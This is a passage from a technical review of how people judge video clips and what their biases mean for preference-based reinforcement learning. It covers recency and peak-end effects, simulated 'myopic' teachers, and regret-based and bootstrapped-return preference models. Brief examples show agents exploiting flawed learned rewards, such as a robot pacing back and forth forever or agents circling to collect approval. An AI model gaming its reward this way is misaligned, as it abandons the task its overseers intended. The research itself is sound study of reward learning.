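At 30 seconds, moving the bad stretch from the start to the end raises the score by about one point out of ten. This is close to the half-point out of five that Aldridge and colleagues measured, but the numbers in this example are invented, and others would give a different gap. At two seconds the order hardly matters because the recency term fades in short clips. The peak term does not fade, so the score is still almost a full point worse than the plain average.

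The formula only partly reproduces duration neglect. Suppose a fault with an impairment of 6 grows from one twentieth to three twentieths of a short clip, and the background impairment is 2. The score rises from 2.6 to 3.4, so the impairment above the background level slightly more than doubles when the fault lasts three times as long. Hands and Avons found that duration had an even weaker effect.

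Hamberg and de Ridder conclude that viewers rely mostly on the worst events in a sequence. Both constants, the 26 seconds and the power of 3, come from ratings of a single three-minute video, so they are rough guides at best for other material.

### Viewers who nearly average

Rehman and Wang, in *Perceptual Experience of Time-Varying Video Quality*, got results that fit averaging better. They compressed five-second scenes at three quality levels and joined them into clips of 10 and 15 seconds. Thirty students scored each clip from 0 to 10 after watching it, and also scored the scenes on their own, so Rehman and Wang could test different rules for predicting the score of a whole clip from the scores of its parts. This is how well some of the rules ranked the 108 three-scene clips, measured by a rank correlation on which 1 is perfect agreement:

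| Rule | Rank correlation with viewers' scores |
|---|---|
| Plain average of the three scenes | .79 |
| Average with weights rising towards the end (1/6, 2/6, 3/6) | .73 |
| Average with weights falling towards the end (3/6, 2/6, 1/6) | .66 |
| Worst scene only | .62 |
| Last scene only | .44 |
| First scene only | .36 |

Rehman and Wang conclude that neither the first scene nor the last has a heavy influence. That is a fair conclusion, but it doesn't rule out a mild recency effect. Over three five-second scenes, the 26-second time constant implies weights of roughly 27%, 33% and 40%, which are much closer to equal than the steeply rising weights in the table. The poor result for the worst scene is harder to reconcile with the claim that viewers rely mostly on the worst events. However, a whole scene is a coarse unit, and a brief fault within one might stand out more than slight blur throughout.

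The students lowered their ratings more for a large drop in quality from one scene to the next than they raised them for an equally large improvement, and small changes had little effect. Rehman and Wang built these tendencies into a model in which viewers keep a running opinion and update it at each scene change. The model reached .84, but they designed it after studying the same ratings they tested it on. If labellers judge behaviour this way, only a non-Markovian reward can represent their preferences.

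The evidence on longer videos conflicts. *Study of Temporal Effects on Subjective Video Quality of Experience* (Bampis, Li and colleagues, 2017) had 56 people watch streaming videos of at least a minute on a mobile device, with realistic drops in quality and pauses for loading. Viewers' overall ratings afterwards showed a recency effect. But Bampis and colleagues cite an earlier study of long videos, which used only two source videos, where simple averaging predicted the ratings better than any other method. Viewers in the 2017 study reacted badly to the loading pauses, as a peak effect would predict, but they also disliked videos that stayed at a low quality throughout to avoid a pause, so a clip can evidently get a bad rating without having one especially bad moment.

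### Sequences with a known total

Experiments with money can show how often people pick the wrong sequence, which these experiments with television clips cannot do because nobody knows a clip's true total quality. In *Choice mechanisms for past, temporally extended outcomes*, Vestergaard and Schultz (2015) showed men sequences of virtual coins of different sizes. An auction beforehand established how much each participant thought a coin of each size was worth. In the main game, the participant inspected two sequences, one after the other, and then chose which to have, which is very similar to comparing two clips. The coins appeared at about three per second, too fast to add up, and the longest sequences had 19 coins and lasted under seven seconds.

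When eight participants chose between two sequences with the same coins, they took the one with rising values 78% of the time. In other pairs, the more valuable sequence was longer but its coins got smaller, while the other was shorter and its coins got larger. They chose the more valuable sequence in only 57% of these pairs, which is not reliably better than chance. A larger group faced every combination of long or short and rising or falling. They picked the less valuable sequence 29% of the time when its order made it more attractive, and 13% of the time when its order made it less attractive.

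The participants did not neglect duration. When the coins showed no upward or downward trend, they chose the longer and more valuable sequence 79% of the time. This may be partly because they were instructed to form an impression of the total value.

Vestergaard and Schultz explain most of the choices with a *leaky integrator*, a running total that each new coin adds to and that drains away at a constant proportional rate. A coin seen s seconds before the end of the sequence counts for

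$$e^{-s/\tau}$$

times its full value, where τ is the time constant. This is the same exponential decay as in Hamberg and de Ridder's model, but the leaky integrator sums the weighted values and does not average them, so longer sequences still tend to score higher. The time constant averaged 12.2 seconds among participants whose totals leaked, with large differences between people. Eight of the 32 participants in the analysis showed no leak at all and simply added. They chose the less valuable sequence 10% of the time, against 24% for the others.

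A rival model, in which participants total the coins correctly but still favour the rising sequence, fitted eight participants best, while the leaky integrator fitted thirteen best. The two models make different predictions for short clips. If early moments count less because they fade, the effect should be small in a two-second clip, whereas a preference for improvement could still affect ratings.

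Vestergaard and Schultz suggest that preferring improvement could be useful in nature, where things that are getting better often keep improving. In their game this preference cost people money, because the chosen sequence never appeared again. So people can favour an improving sequence even when they gain nothing by considering what comes next.

Langer, Sarin and Weber (2000), in *The retrospective evaluation of payment sequences*, found that the summed-reward assumption holds fairly well under some conditions. When people simply received a series of payments, most chose the sequence with the highest total, and no other feature of the sequence had a systematic effect. When the payments depended on their effort and performance in strenuous tasks, people often failed to choose the highest total. They showed strong duration neglect and a weaker but still significant end effect, and the number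 of especially large losses strongly influenced which sequence they preferred.

The strenuous tasks made people feel something about each payment, but they also took up attention that people could have used for adding, so either effect could explain the bias. If feelings cause it, labellers should be less biased, because they have no stake in the robot's success. But labellers also see no numbers to add and may spend only a few seconds on each comparison. In that respect, labelling is more like judging Vestergaard and Schultz's rapid coins than like receiving a series of payments.

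### How viewing conditions change the weights

These experiments directly tested only one remedy for recency, rating while watching, with mixed results. It removed the effect for Hands and Avons's 30-second sequences. But viewers in the streaming experiment of Bampis and colleagues also rated continuously, and their overall verdicts still gave more weight to recent material. Fredrickson and Kahneman's students rated each film continuously with a knob and still neglected duration. Perhaps continuous rating helps only while viewers can remember most of their own ratings.

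Replay and side-by-side viewing have less direct support. *On the Optimal Presentation Duration for Subjective Video Quality Assessment* (Mercer Moss, Wang and colleagues, 2016) describes a procedure that lets viewers replay each version as often as they like. In an earlier comparison, this procedure gave more accurate ratings than a single viewing with the same number of people. Replay gives viewers another look at the early part of a clip, but the greater accuracy doesn't show that the recency effect shrank. Replay also takes longer.

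When two clips play side by side, viewers don't have to remember one while they watch the other. Pinson and Wolf object that viewers have to shift their attention between the two pictures, and a viewer who is looking left may miss a brief fault on the right. When clips were shown one after the other, Pinson and Wolf found that viewers fairly often mixed them up and gave each one the other's score. In reward learning, a mix-up like this would reverse a confident preference, and would do the most damage in the easiest comparisons.

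Longer clips may also make viewers more lenient. Mercer Moss and colleagues cite a study in which clips of one to four minutes got higher quality ratings than clips of 10 to 30 seconds. The researchers thought that viewers of the longer clips became absorbed in the content and paid less attention to the picture. Labellers of robot clips are supposed to attend to the content, so this effect may not carry over to them.

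### Two seconds and one minute

For clips of one or two seconds, like those in the 2017 system, fading memory should have little effect. With Hamberg and de Ridder's time constant, the first moment of a two-second clip has 93% of the weight of the last, and with Vestergaard and Schultz's average it has 85%. The whole clip also fits within Pinson and Wolf's 9 to 15 seconds. A single bad moment could still dominate the judgement, because the peak term does not depend on clip length. A labeller might therefore reject a fast robot for one kerb strike even when its partial return is higher. A sudden decline might also count for more than an equal improvement, as it did for Rehman and Wang's students.

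These are extrapolations, since Hamberg and de Ridder's shortest segments lasted ten seconds. Very short clips also give viewers little time to see what is happening. Mercer Moss and colleagues showed 24 students pairs of original and degraded clips lasting between 1.5 and 10 seconds. The students distinguished the two versions slightly less well at 1.5 seconds than at 5 seconds or more, and the loss was greatest when the difference was moderately visible. When asked for the shortest clips they felt confident judging, twelve students said five seconds, eight said three, and one said 1.5. Errors in labels for very short clips may therefore come more from uncertainty about what happened than from weighting some moments more than others.

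The order of events should matter a good deal in a one-minute clip. The last 15 seconds carry about half of the total weight if the time constant is 26 seconds, and about 70% if it is 12 seconds. Suppose one robot drives badly for ten seconds and then well for fifty, while another does the same things in the opposite order, so that their partial returns are equal. With impairments of 6 for the bad driving and 2 for the good, Hamberg and de Ridder's formula gives the first robot an impairment score of 2.7 and the second a score of 4.3. A labeller who judged behaviour the way their viewers judged pictures would therefore clearly prefer the first robot. The gap may be smaller in practice, because one study found that averaging worked best on long videos and because people may remember a collision better than a blurred picture.

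## Simulated teachers who favour the end of a clip

To measure how much a viewer's recency effect harms a trained agent, researchers need to know what the viewer really wanted. But they can't look up a person's true reward function, and collecting enough human labels to compare several algorithms takes too long. They therefore often replace the viewer with a program that knows the true rewards, as Christiano and colleagues did in their second test, and then use the same rewards to score the trained agent.

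*B-Pref* (Lee, Smith and colleagues, 2021) turned this idea into a shared set of tests. Earlier experiments had mostly simulated a viewer who adds up the true rewards perfectly, which Lee and colleagues consider unrealistic. They added five imperfect viewers, or *teachers*, each with a single flaw. The *myopic teacher* gives more weight to the end of a clip.

### The formula and its weights

The myopic teacher scores a clip of H steps as

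$$\text{score} = \sum_{t=1}^{H} \gamma^{H-t}\, r_t,$$

where r_t is the true reward at step t and γ is a number between 0 and 1. The final step gets full weight, and each earlier step gets γ times the weight of the step after it. Setting γ to 1 gives the ordinary partial return. In the tests γ is 0.9, and the teacher always picks the clip with the higher score.

On the benchmark's walking tasks, a clip has 50 steps. The weight divides among them like this:

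| Steps | Share of total weight |
|---|---|
| 1–10 | 1% |
| 11–20 | 3% |
| 21–30 | 8% |
| 31–40 | 23% |
| 41–50 | 65% |

The last step counts about 175 times as much as the first. Suppose a robot earns one point for each good step and nothing for the others. The myopic teacher gives a score of 6.5 to a clip that is good only in its last 10 steps, and 1.2 to a clip that is good only in its first 30 steps. It therefore always picks the clip with the good ending, although that clip's partial return is 10 and the other's is 30.

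The other teachers have different flaws. The *stochastic* teacher chooses at random, using the probabilities from the standard preference model, so it errs mostly on close pairs. The *mistaken* teacher reverses the correct choice 10% of the time, however easy the pair. A third gives no answer when both clips are poor, and a fourth declares a tie when the partial returns are close.

The myopic teacher always gives the same answer to the same pair of clips, unlike the stochastic and mistaken teachers. But a reward model that weights all steps equally can't reproduce all of the teacher's answers, because its sum ignores the order of the steps.

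### Three meanings of "myopic"

Calling the B-Pref teacher "myopic" is confusing because the word usually means short-sighted, and this teacher discounts the past. In reinforcement learning, a myopic agent discounts the future heavily. Knox and Stone (2014), in *Framing Reinforcement Learning from Human Reward*, call an agent fully myopic when its discount factor γ is 0, so that it maximises only its immediate reward. This usage describes the agent's objective and is unrelated to how a viewer remembers a clip.

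Confusing the two kinds of discounting can reverse a preference. The simulated teacher in *Preference-based Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2025) discounts rewards forward from the first step of the clip, as an agent would, so it favours the start. With γ at 0.9, forward discounting would score the clip with 30 good steps at the start at 9.6 and the clip with 10 good steps at the end at 0.1.

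A third use of the word concerns people who train an agent live. In Knox and Stone's experiments, a trainer watches the agent and presses one key to reward it or another to punish it. People take a moment to react, so the program spreads each key press over the last few actions. In TAMER, their earlier training method, the agent takes the action it expects the trainer to approve of most, ignoring any approval that might come later. The trainer can still be far-sighted, for instance by rewarding a turn because it leads to the goal. The feedback refers to recent actions because the trainer gives it as they happen.

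Knox and Stone found a good reason for agents to treat live feedback this way. Trainers tend to give more reward than punishment, and in a small maze that ended at a goal, 86.6% of them created loops in which the agent could collect approval forever. An agent that valued future approval highly had an incentive to keep circling, and performance was best at low values of γ. But when the agent returned to the start after each success and carried on, a γ of 0.99 worked well.

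Chuang, Zhang and colleagues (2020) had several hundred people train cartoon dogs to walk home from any of four tiles (*Using Machine Teaching to Investigate Human Assumptions when Teaching Reinforcement Learners*). People succeeded with about half of the dogs whose γ was 0, but with only 22% to 25% of those whose γ was 0.9. An optimal teaching program would need 11 steps on average for either kind of dog. People evidently find it easier to teach a learner that responds only to immediate feedback, but this isn't evidence that they judge a finished clip by its end. Of the three meanings, only the B-Pref teacher's is a recency effect.

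### How much the myopic teacher harms training

Lee and colleagues tested two algorithms, PrefPPO and PEBBLE. PrefPPO is their version of the 2017 system with a newer reinforcement learning method. PEBBLE lets the agent explore before the first comparison and recalculates the rewards for all the agent's past experience whenever the reward model changes. The four tasks were walking on two legs, walking on four legs, pressing a button with a robot arm and sweeping an object into a hole. They ran each combination ten times and compared the trained agents with agents that had learned from the true reward.

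PEBBLE did better than PrefPPO on most tasks. Both did fairly well with the ideal teacher and with the teachers who declared ties or skipped pairs, but often did badly with the mistaken and stochastic teachers. Lee and colleagues name wrong labels as the main weakness of existing methods. Their discussion doesn't list the myopic teacher as either harmful or harmless.

In *RIME*, Cheng, Xiong and colleagues (2024) compared PEBBLE with two methods built on it, MRN and their own method, RIME. MRN adjusts the reward model to improve the agent's own estimates of future reward, and RIME is meant to filter out wrong labels. The results are averages over five runs, with the ideal teacher's result first and the myopic teacher's second. They are given as true reward per episode for the walking tasks and as success rate for the arm tasks.

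| Task | PEBBLE | MRN | RIME |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-legged walking | 877 → 763 | 914 → 882 | 959 → 952 |
| Four-legged walking | 620 → 623 | 683 → 526 | 678 → 688 |
| Pressing a button | 100% → 100% | 100% → 100% | 100% → 100% |
| Hammering | 37% → 48% | 67% → 42% | 56% → 71% |

The methods did not consistently do worse with the myopic teacher than with the ideal one. Two did better at hammering, almost certainly by luck, since results on that task varied enormously from run to run. The large drops could also be due to chance. PEBBLE's loss of 115 points on the two-legged task is about one and a half standard errors, and MRN's losses on the four-legged task and at hammering are smaller when measured in standard errors. RIME's seven-point loss on the two-legged task is the clearest difference, because its runs there were nearly identical, but it is a loss of less than 1%.

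Random errors can do far more damage than myopia. When the mistaken teacher reversed 30% of the choices, PEBBLE scored 431 on two legs and 125 on four, and succeeded 22% of the time with the button and 9% with the hammer, even though Cheng and colleagues gave it two to four times as many comparisons as they used at an error rate of 10%. At the 10% rate, however, PEBBLE scored 749 on two legs, about the same as with the myopic teacher. A recency effect of this strength may therefore sometimes lower scores as much as a modest number of random errors, and five runs are too few to rule that out.

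The losses may be small partly because clips start and stop at arbitrary points, so a given kind of behaviour appears early in some clips and late in others.

### Filters made for random errors

RIME's good results don't necessarily mean that it detects recency. Its filter relies on the fact that neural networks tend to learn general patterns before they memorise exceptions. RIME therefore treats a label that strongly contradicts the reward model's current prediction as probably wrong and leaves it out of training. If the model gave the teacher's answer a probability below one in a thousand, RIME reverses the label. This makes sense for random errors, but a myopic teacher's errors follow a rule, which the reward model may partly learn. RIME also starts training the reward model before the first comparison, which could explain its good results with several kinds of teacher.

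In *Evaluating Feature Dependent Noise in Preference-based Reinforcement Learning*, Li, Kethireddy and Das (2026) made errors depend on the clips themselves, for example by reversing labels more often when two clips were similar or when the reward model was unsure. In some of these settings RIME did much worse than with uniformly random errors, and in most of them, methods with no filter could beat it. On the two-legged walker, however, RIME handled errors tied to differences in the force at the robot's joints more easily than random ones. Li and colleagues did not test the myopic teacher, but its errors also depend on what the clips contain, so these results are a reason for caution.

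Recent studies have done little to isolate the effect of recency. *Residual Reward Models* (2025) uses only the stochastic and mistaken teachers from B-Pref. *Deployable Human Preference Alignment in Robotics* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) includes the myopic teacher but mixes it with the other four flaws. Its method sorts 30 simulated users into groups with similar tastes and learns one reward function per group. The users label single 50-step clips as good or bad, and the simulation picks one of the five flaws at random for each label. The myopic flaw uses γ = 0.9 at the milder noise level and γ = 0.85 at the stronger one, where the last ten steps get 80% of the weight.

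The noise altered 16% of the labels at the milder level and 28% at the stronger one, and the method largely kept its advantage over competing methods. But only about one label in five went through the myopic formula. Under Kim and colleagues' settings, the stochastic flaw reverses at least 38% of the labels it is applied to, and these reversals make up nearly half of the altered labels at the milder level. A method could therefore do well in this test while handling recency badly.

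### How closely the teacher resembles a person

Lee and colleagues chose a γ of 0.9 and did not fit it to human choices. This value is extreme for a short clip. If 50 steps last two seconds, the exponential decay that Hamberg and de Ridder fitted to video ratings corresponds to a γ of about 0.998, and the average decay among Vestergaard and Schultz's leaky participants to about 0.997. A γ of 0.9 would match those decay rates only if the 50 steps lasted between one and two minutes. For clips of a second or two, the myopic teacher therefore probably exaggerates how much people forget.

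In another respect, the myopic teacher understates people's bias, because its formula has no term for the peak. If a delivery robot loses 20 points for hitting a kerb at step 10 of 50, the teacher's score for the clip falls by only 0.3. A person who judged the clip by its worst moment would probably reject it. An algorithm that works well with the myopic teacher could still fail with people who give too much weight to one dramatic mistake.

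The formula implies a kind of duration neglect. If every step earns the same reward, a 100-step clip scores only 0.5% more than a 50-step clip, because the extra steps at the start have almost no weight. However, Lee and colleagues never compare clips of different lengths, so their benchmark can't show how this affects the learned reward.

The choice of tasks probably reduces the measured effect too. All four have dense rewards, so the agent earns something at nearly every step, and Lee and colleagues leave sparse rewards to future work. A walker's behaviour usually changes little within a clip, so the last ten steps are a good sample of the whole. If step rewards followed a bell curve and were independent of one another, the myopic and ideal teachers would disagree on about 29% of randomly chosen 50-step pairs. If half of the variation came from lasting differences between clips, such as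 one walker being upright while another lies on the ground, they would disagree on about 6%. The real rate could be higher, because the program selects pairs that are hard to predict. Tasks with a single collision or a single success would be a more demanding test.

Comparisons with real viewers suggest that simulated teachers in general may not reliably reflect human judgements. *Preference Transformer* (2023) reports high rates of disagreement between people and ideal simulated teachers on every task examined, and warns that tests with simulated teachers can mislead. In *Direct Preference-based Policy Optimization without Reward Modeling* (2023), one competing method did much worse with simulated labels than with human ones, so the choice of teacher can change which method looks best.

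These disagreements don't always ruin the trained policy. Over seven datasets, the method in *Video-Based Optimal Transport for Feedback-Efficient Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) averaged 78.6 with simulated labels and 75.5 with human ones. Most of the gap came from two datasets of a two-legged walker. On one of them, the score fell from 108 with simulated labels to 91 with human ones.

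Cheng and colleagues also asked five students with no background in robotics to teach a simulated one-legged robot to do backflips. Nearly 40% of the students' choices contradicted a reward function that experts had written for the task, yet RIME learned to do consecutive backflips from 100 comparisons. The students may have favoured clips that ended well, had a different idea of a good backflip, or found the clips hard to judge. Cheng and colleagues concede that the errors in B-Pref may differ from those that people make, and they call for simulated errors that are more like human ones.

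## Judging a clip by where it leads

A viewer who remembers a clip perfectly may still judge it by its ending, because the last frame usually gives the best clue to what happens next.

*Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2022) illustrates this with two clips of a car moving fast near a brick wall. In the first, the car heads for the wall, and the clip stops just before the crash. In the second, the car is already close to crashing but ends up with only a scrape. The scrape reduces the reward, while the first car has lost nothing yet, so a viewer who added up the rewards would prefer the first clip. Knox and colleagues suspect that most people would prefer the second.

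The peak-end rule could also lead to that choice, because a viewer may feel alarm at the last frame. Greater weight on recent rewards doesn't explain the choice, because the doomed car loses no reward before its clip stops.

### Regret, one step at a time

The *value* of a state, written V, is the return that an agent can expect from that state onward if it always acts as well as possible. Suppose for now that every action has a predictable result. If a step starts in state $s_t$, earns reward $r_t$ and leads to state $s_{t+1}$, its regret is

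$$V(s_t) - \big[r_t + V(s_{t+1})\big].$$

This is what the agent could have expected before the step, minus what it earned and can still expect afterwards. The best action has a regret of zero, and any worse action has a positive regret. Adding up the regrets in a three-step clip gives

$$[V_0 - r_0 - V_1] + [V_1 - r_1 - V_2] + [V_2 - r_2 - V_3] = V_0 - (r_0 + r_1 + r_2 + V_3).$$

The values of the states in the middle cancel. For a clip of any length, then,

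$$\text{regret} = V(\text{start}) - \big(\text{partial return} + V(\text{end})\big).$$

The regret of a clip is how much the agent's decisions lowered its expected return. The preference model of Knox and colleagues keeps the logistic formula but replaces partial return with regret, so the probability of preferring A to B is logistic(regret of B − regret of A).

Suppose a delivery robot earns 50 for reaching the customer's door and loses 1 for every other move. It starts five moves from the door, where V is 46. In clip A it takes two steps toward the door, and in clip B two steps away. Both clips have a partial return of −2, so the standard model predicts an even split. But clip A ends three moves from the door, where V is 48, so its regret is 46 − (−2 + 48) = 0. Clip B ends seven moves away, where V is 44, so its regret is 4. The regret model predicts that 98 viewers in 100 will choose A,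 even if they remember every step and weight them all equally, because the last frame shows how far the robot still has to go.

A clip also looks better if it started from a worse position, given the same rewards and the same final position. A preference for improvement would have a similar effect, but fading memory alone would not.

If actions have uncertain results, a good decision can turn out badly. Knox and colleagues' general definition of regret therefore uses the expected result of each action, which removes the effect of luck. A clip that includes a lottery win has a high partial return, but buying the ticket may still have been a bad decision. Knox and colleagues accept that people could judge either the decision or the outcome, and that training and the labelling interface could influence which.

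Judging clips by the decisions in them can also reveal more than judging them by their outcomes. Suppose an agent can take a safe zero or a gamble that wins 11 points or loses 10 with equal probability. A viewer who adds up rewards without error prefers a win to the safe option and the safe option to a loss. The ranking would be the same if the win were worth only 9 points, which would make the gamble a bad idea, so no number of these choices can show whether the agent should gamble. A viewer who judges by regret prefers the gamble when the win is worth 11 points, even if it loses, and the safe option when the win is worth 9. Knox and colleagues prove that unlimited regret-based choices always identify the best policies.

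### Fifty people and a delivery van

To see how people choose, Knox and colleagues recruited 143 workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, to judge clips of a van on a 10-by-10 grid. Reaching the destination earned 50 points, hitting a sheep lost 50, and either one ended the run. Any other move lost 1 point on white road or 2 on brick. A coin added 1 point to that score, and a roadblock subtracted 1.

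The participants learned these rewards as dollar amounts and practised driving the van. Each then compared 40 to 50 pairs of clips, most of them three moves long, and could answer "left", "right", "same" or "can't tell". Knox and colleagues removed 58 people who did badly on a comprehension quiz, and another 35 who at least once preferred hitting a sheep to avoiding it. That left 1,812 preferences from 50 people, about a third of those who took part. The results therefore describe people who understood the task well.

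The table below shows how well several models predicted participants' answers, measured by average loss on choices not used to fit them. The last column converts each loss into the typical probability the model gave to a participant's answer.

| Model | Loss | Typical probability |
|---|---|---|
| Guessing | 0.69 | 50% |
| Partial return | 0.62 | 54% |
| Regret | 0.57 | 56% |
| Partial return, start value and end value, with fitted weights | 0.55 | 58% |

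Regret predicted people's choices better than partial return did, but neither predicted them well, partly because no model can get a loss below 0.69 when the answer is "same". Knox and colleagues chose many of the pairs of clips because the two models disagreed on them, so the gap might be smaller for randomly chosen pairs.

Knox and colleagues tested this more directly by holding the difference in partial return fixed. They looked separately at pairs of clips whose partial returns differed by exactly 1 point and pairs that differed by 2. In both groups, people's choices had a rank correlation of about .3 or more with the difference in how much state value changed over the clips. People were therefore responding to something besides the sum of the rewards they had learned.

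When the fitted weights are scaled so that a point of reward within the clip counts as 1, a point of end-state value counts as 0.94 and a point of start-state value as −0.53. The regret model requires 1, 1 and −1. Participants thus counted the future almost as heavily as the present, but subtracted only about half as much of the start state's value as the model requires. Perhaps they didn't think much about the van's starting position. Fading memory could also have reduced its weight, though the clips were only three moves long, so there was little to forget.

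Knox and colleagues did not test a peak-end or recency model in the main results or the appendices. The appendices add the model with fitted weights, a model that ignores the starting state, and versions in which people sometimes answer at random. The study is good evidence that regret describes these choices better than plain summation does, but it can't show whether regret describes them better than the peak-end rule does.

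If people judged only by the dollar amounts, recency alone could not explain a preference for moving toward the destination, because a move on white road costs a dollar in either direction. But participants may have felt pleased by each move toward the destination and annoyed by each move away. Someone who judged mainly by the last of these feelings would also favour clips that ended with progress, and those clips tend to gain state value.

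With the full set of preferences, both the regret model and the summing model led to nearly optimal driving, but with random subsets of 18 to 90 preferences, the regret model did so more often. Even with larger samples, the summing model depended on pairs containing clips in which the run ended early. When Knox and colleagues left those pairs out, it learned a policy far worse than random driving, while the regret model remained nearly optimal. This failure comes from a limit on what a summing model can learn from comparisons and has little to do with how people judge clips.

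### When foresight is read as reward

Most systems assume that viewers add up rewards, whether or not they do. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2024) worked out what such a system learns from people who choose by regret in *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking It for Reward*. A clip's regret is also a sum with one number per step, so the standard formula can fit these choices perfectly. But the number it learns for each step is the *optimal advantage*, which is the step's regret with the sign reversed. The best action in any state has an advantage of 0, and worse actions have negative advantages. For the delivery robot, a step toward the door gets 0 and a step away gets −2, although the true reward is −1 for both.

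An agent that treats these advantages as rewards will learn the right behaviour if they are exact. Its highest possible total is zero, which it can reach only by taking the best action at every step. It should also learn faster, because each advantage already reflects future rewards. In 100 simulated grid tasks, a standard learning algorithm learned faster from advantages than from the true rewards, even when the advantages were estimates. Knox and colleagues suggest that this may explain why the summed-reward assumption works well in practice even though it describes people poorly. This explanation would also fit the Enduro labellers, who rewarded progress toward overtaking.

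Errors in the learned numbers can cause problems. As with any summing model, comparisons of equally long clips can't reveal whether a constant has been added to every number. Suppose the program learns numbers that are all 1.5 too high. A robot that steps away from the door and back earns −0.5 + 1.5 = 1 point per round trip, so it can earn more by pacing back and forth forever than by delivering the parcel. If the numbers are too low, an agent that should keep going may end its task as soon as possible.

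In an earlier version of the paper, Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2023) compared agents that treated learned advantages as rewards with agents that took the action with the highest advantage in each state. The two kinds of agent performed differently in only 75 of 1,080 runs. In 73 of those, the kind that did better was the one predicted from whether the agent could gain net positive reward by repeating a loop.

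A partial remedy is to include clips that continue after the task has ended and set the reward for those extra steps to zero, which gives the other learned numbers a fixed point of comparison. The early-ending clips in the van experiment also provided such a point, which is why the summing model failed without them. Knox and colleagues warn that even with this remedy, the learned numbers often contain an arbitrary bias toward or against finishing. A program that followed the regret model exactly made all the choices in these tests, so the results do not show what happens when viewers combine foresight with a recency effect.

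### Viewers who are wrong about the future

Regret assumes that viewers know what the best possible agent would do next. Marklund and Van Roy (2024), in *Choice Between Partial Trajectories*, replace this with whatever the viewer happens to believe. Their *bootstrapped return* is

$$\text{partial return} + \hat V(\text{end}),$$

where $\hat V$ is the viewer's own estimate of the return still to come, which may be badly wrong. Unlike regret, this score ignores the value of the starting state.

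Their example is a robot looking for treasure on a grid. In one clip the robot takes a single step toward the left edge, and in the other it takes two steps. Each step has a small negative reward, so a viewer who adds up rewards prefers the shorter clip. A viewer who thinks the left edge is a dead end may well prefer the longer one. But a viewer who believes the grid wraps around, so that a robot leaving on the left reappears on the right next to the treasure, will prefer the step to the left. If the grid does not wrap around, a program that knows the real map and assumes the viewer chooses by regret will conclude that the viewer wants the robot at the left edge. A program that fits the bootstrapped return can instead attribute the mistaken belief to $\hat V$ and still learn the right reward.

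Marklund and Van Roy tested this with two simulated viewers on a 5-by-5 grid. Both wanted the robot in the top right corner, but one wrongly believed it could pass through the outer walls. The program recovered the same reward function from either viewer's choices. It needed about 15,000 comparisons of three-state clips to bring the typical error to 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1, a lot for a grid with 25 squares. Larger differences in $\hat V$ slowed learning further. Learning was faster when the program compared only clips that ended in the same square, because the viewer's estimate of the future then cancels out.

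The table shows when a program with unlimited data learns a reward that matches the viewer's goals, according to Marklund and Van Roy. They assume the program knows how the environment really works whenever it needs that knowledge.

| How the viewer chooses | Program assumes partial return | Program assumes regret | Program assumes bootstrapped return |
|---|---|---|---|
| By partial return | Yes | Not always | Yes |
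| By regret, with correct beliefs | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| By regret, with wrong beliefs | No | No | No |
| By bootstrapped return | Not always | Not always | Yes |

In theory, this makes the bootstrapped return the safest of the three assumptions, but the table doesn't include a viewer with a recency effect, and the simulations involved no people. The model is also hard to use as a test of foresight because $\hat V$ is flexible. If viewers liked clips whose last frame looked good, without thinking about the future, the fitted $\hat V$ would capture much of that preference. The learned reward might be better as a result, but a good fit would not show that the viewers were looking ahead.

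### A route for perfect drivers only

Even viewers who know the environment well may expect too much of the agent. *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* (Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a car that can reach its destination by a short road along a cliff edge or a longer road away from it. (RLHF stands for reinforcement learning from human feedback.) A clip of flawless driving along the cliff has no regret, because a perfect driver should take the short road. But if the trained car drives imperfectly, training it on a preference for that clip may lead it to drive off the cliff. The paper argues that viewers should judge each action by what a driver of the agent's likely ability would do afterwards.

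They tested this on a small grid with a reward of 200 at the goal, −200 at each of two cliff squares, and −1 for every other move. The agent took random actions at a set rate, and a simulated labeller assumed a rate that could be right or wrong. When the agent never acted at random, a labeller who knew this produced an average return of 7.9, against 3.5 for one who thought half of its actions were random. When half of its actions really were random, the correct belief gave −7.4 and a belief that none were gave −8.5. At a 10% rate, however, the labeller who wrongly assumed no random actions did better than the accurate one, 3.1 against 1.5. Correct beliefs usually led to higher returns, but sometimes only slightly.

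Dandekar and colleagues also recruited 259 people for an experiment and analysed the answers of 138, in three equal groups. One group first watched a simulated car drive well, another watched it drift across lanes and crash, and a control group saw neither video. Everyone then compared 15 pairs of clips of the car driving legally, one faster and one more cautious in each pair. The analysis used only answers given with extremely high confidence. People who had seen the crash favoured the cautious clips more than those who had seen good driving. The difference was small but statistically significant (p = 0.015). Neither group differed significantly from the control group.

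Everyone's clips came from the same set, so a fixed weight on the peak or the end can't explain the difference between the groups. People's beliefs about the car affected how they judged it. But the crash video could have worked in another way, perhaps by making people pay more attention to risky moments within the clips. The difference also doesn't show whether participants were thinking about what the car would do after the clip ended or how it would handle the same stretch of road next time.

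### The same rewards in a different order

A cleaner test would compare two clips that have the same start state, the same end state and the same rewards in a different order. A viewer who looks ahead would have no reason to prefer either clip, because the future is the same for both.

The delivery grid makes such pairs easy to build. A van has to cross a three-by-three block of white road between opposite corners, which takes four moves. One route passes a coin on the first move and a roadblock on the third, for rewards of 0, −1, −2 and −1. The other passes a roadblock on the first move and a coin on the third, for rewards of −2, −1, 0 and −1, so both routes total −4.

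| How the viewer judges | Predicted preference |
|---|---|
| Partial return | None |
| Deterministic regret | None |
| Bootstrapped return | None |
| Recency effect | The route with the late coin |
| Peak-end rule, if the "end" covers the last two moves | The route with the late coin |
| Discounting later rewards | The route with the early coin |

B-Pref's myopic teacher would always choose the route with the late coin, which it scores at −3.3, over the other, which it scores at −3.6. The peak-end rule predicts no preference if only the last move counts as the end, because both vans enter the same square on that move. A better test of that rule would make the final move differ between the clips. For example, a robot could reach the same spot over smooth ground in one clip and over rough ground in the other.

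None of the papers by Knox and colleagues, Marklund and Van Roy, or Dandekar and colleagues reports such a test. The van experiment came close, since some of its pairs showed two runs that started in the same square and finished at the same destination or sheep. But the analysis did not cover the order of the rewards, and with three moves, only the first two rewards could change places. The experiment also didn't include pairs of unfinished runs that stopped in the same square, which would have been more useful here.

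The closest evidence comes from Vestergaard and Schultz's coin game, where people favoured rising sequences even though nothing followed them. However, judging a robot may be different from collecting money.

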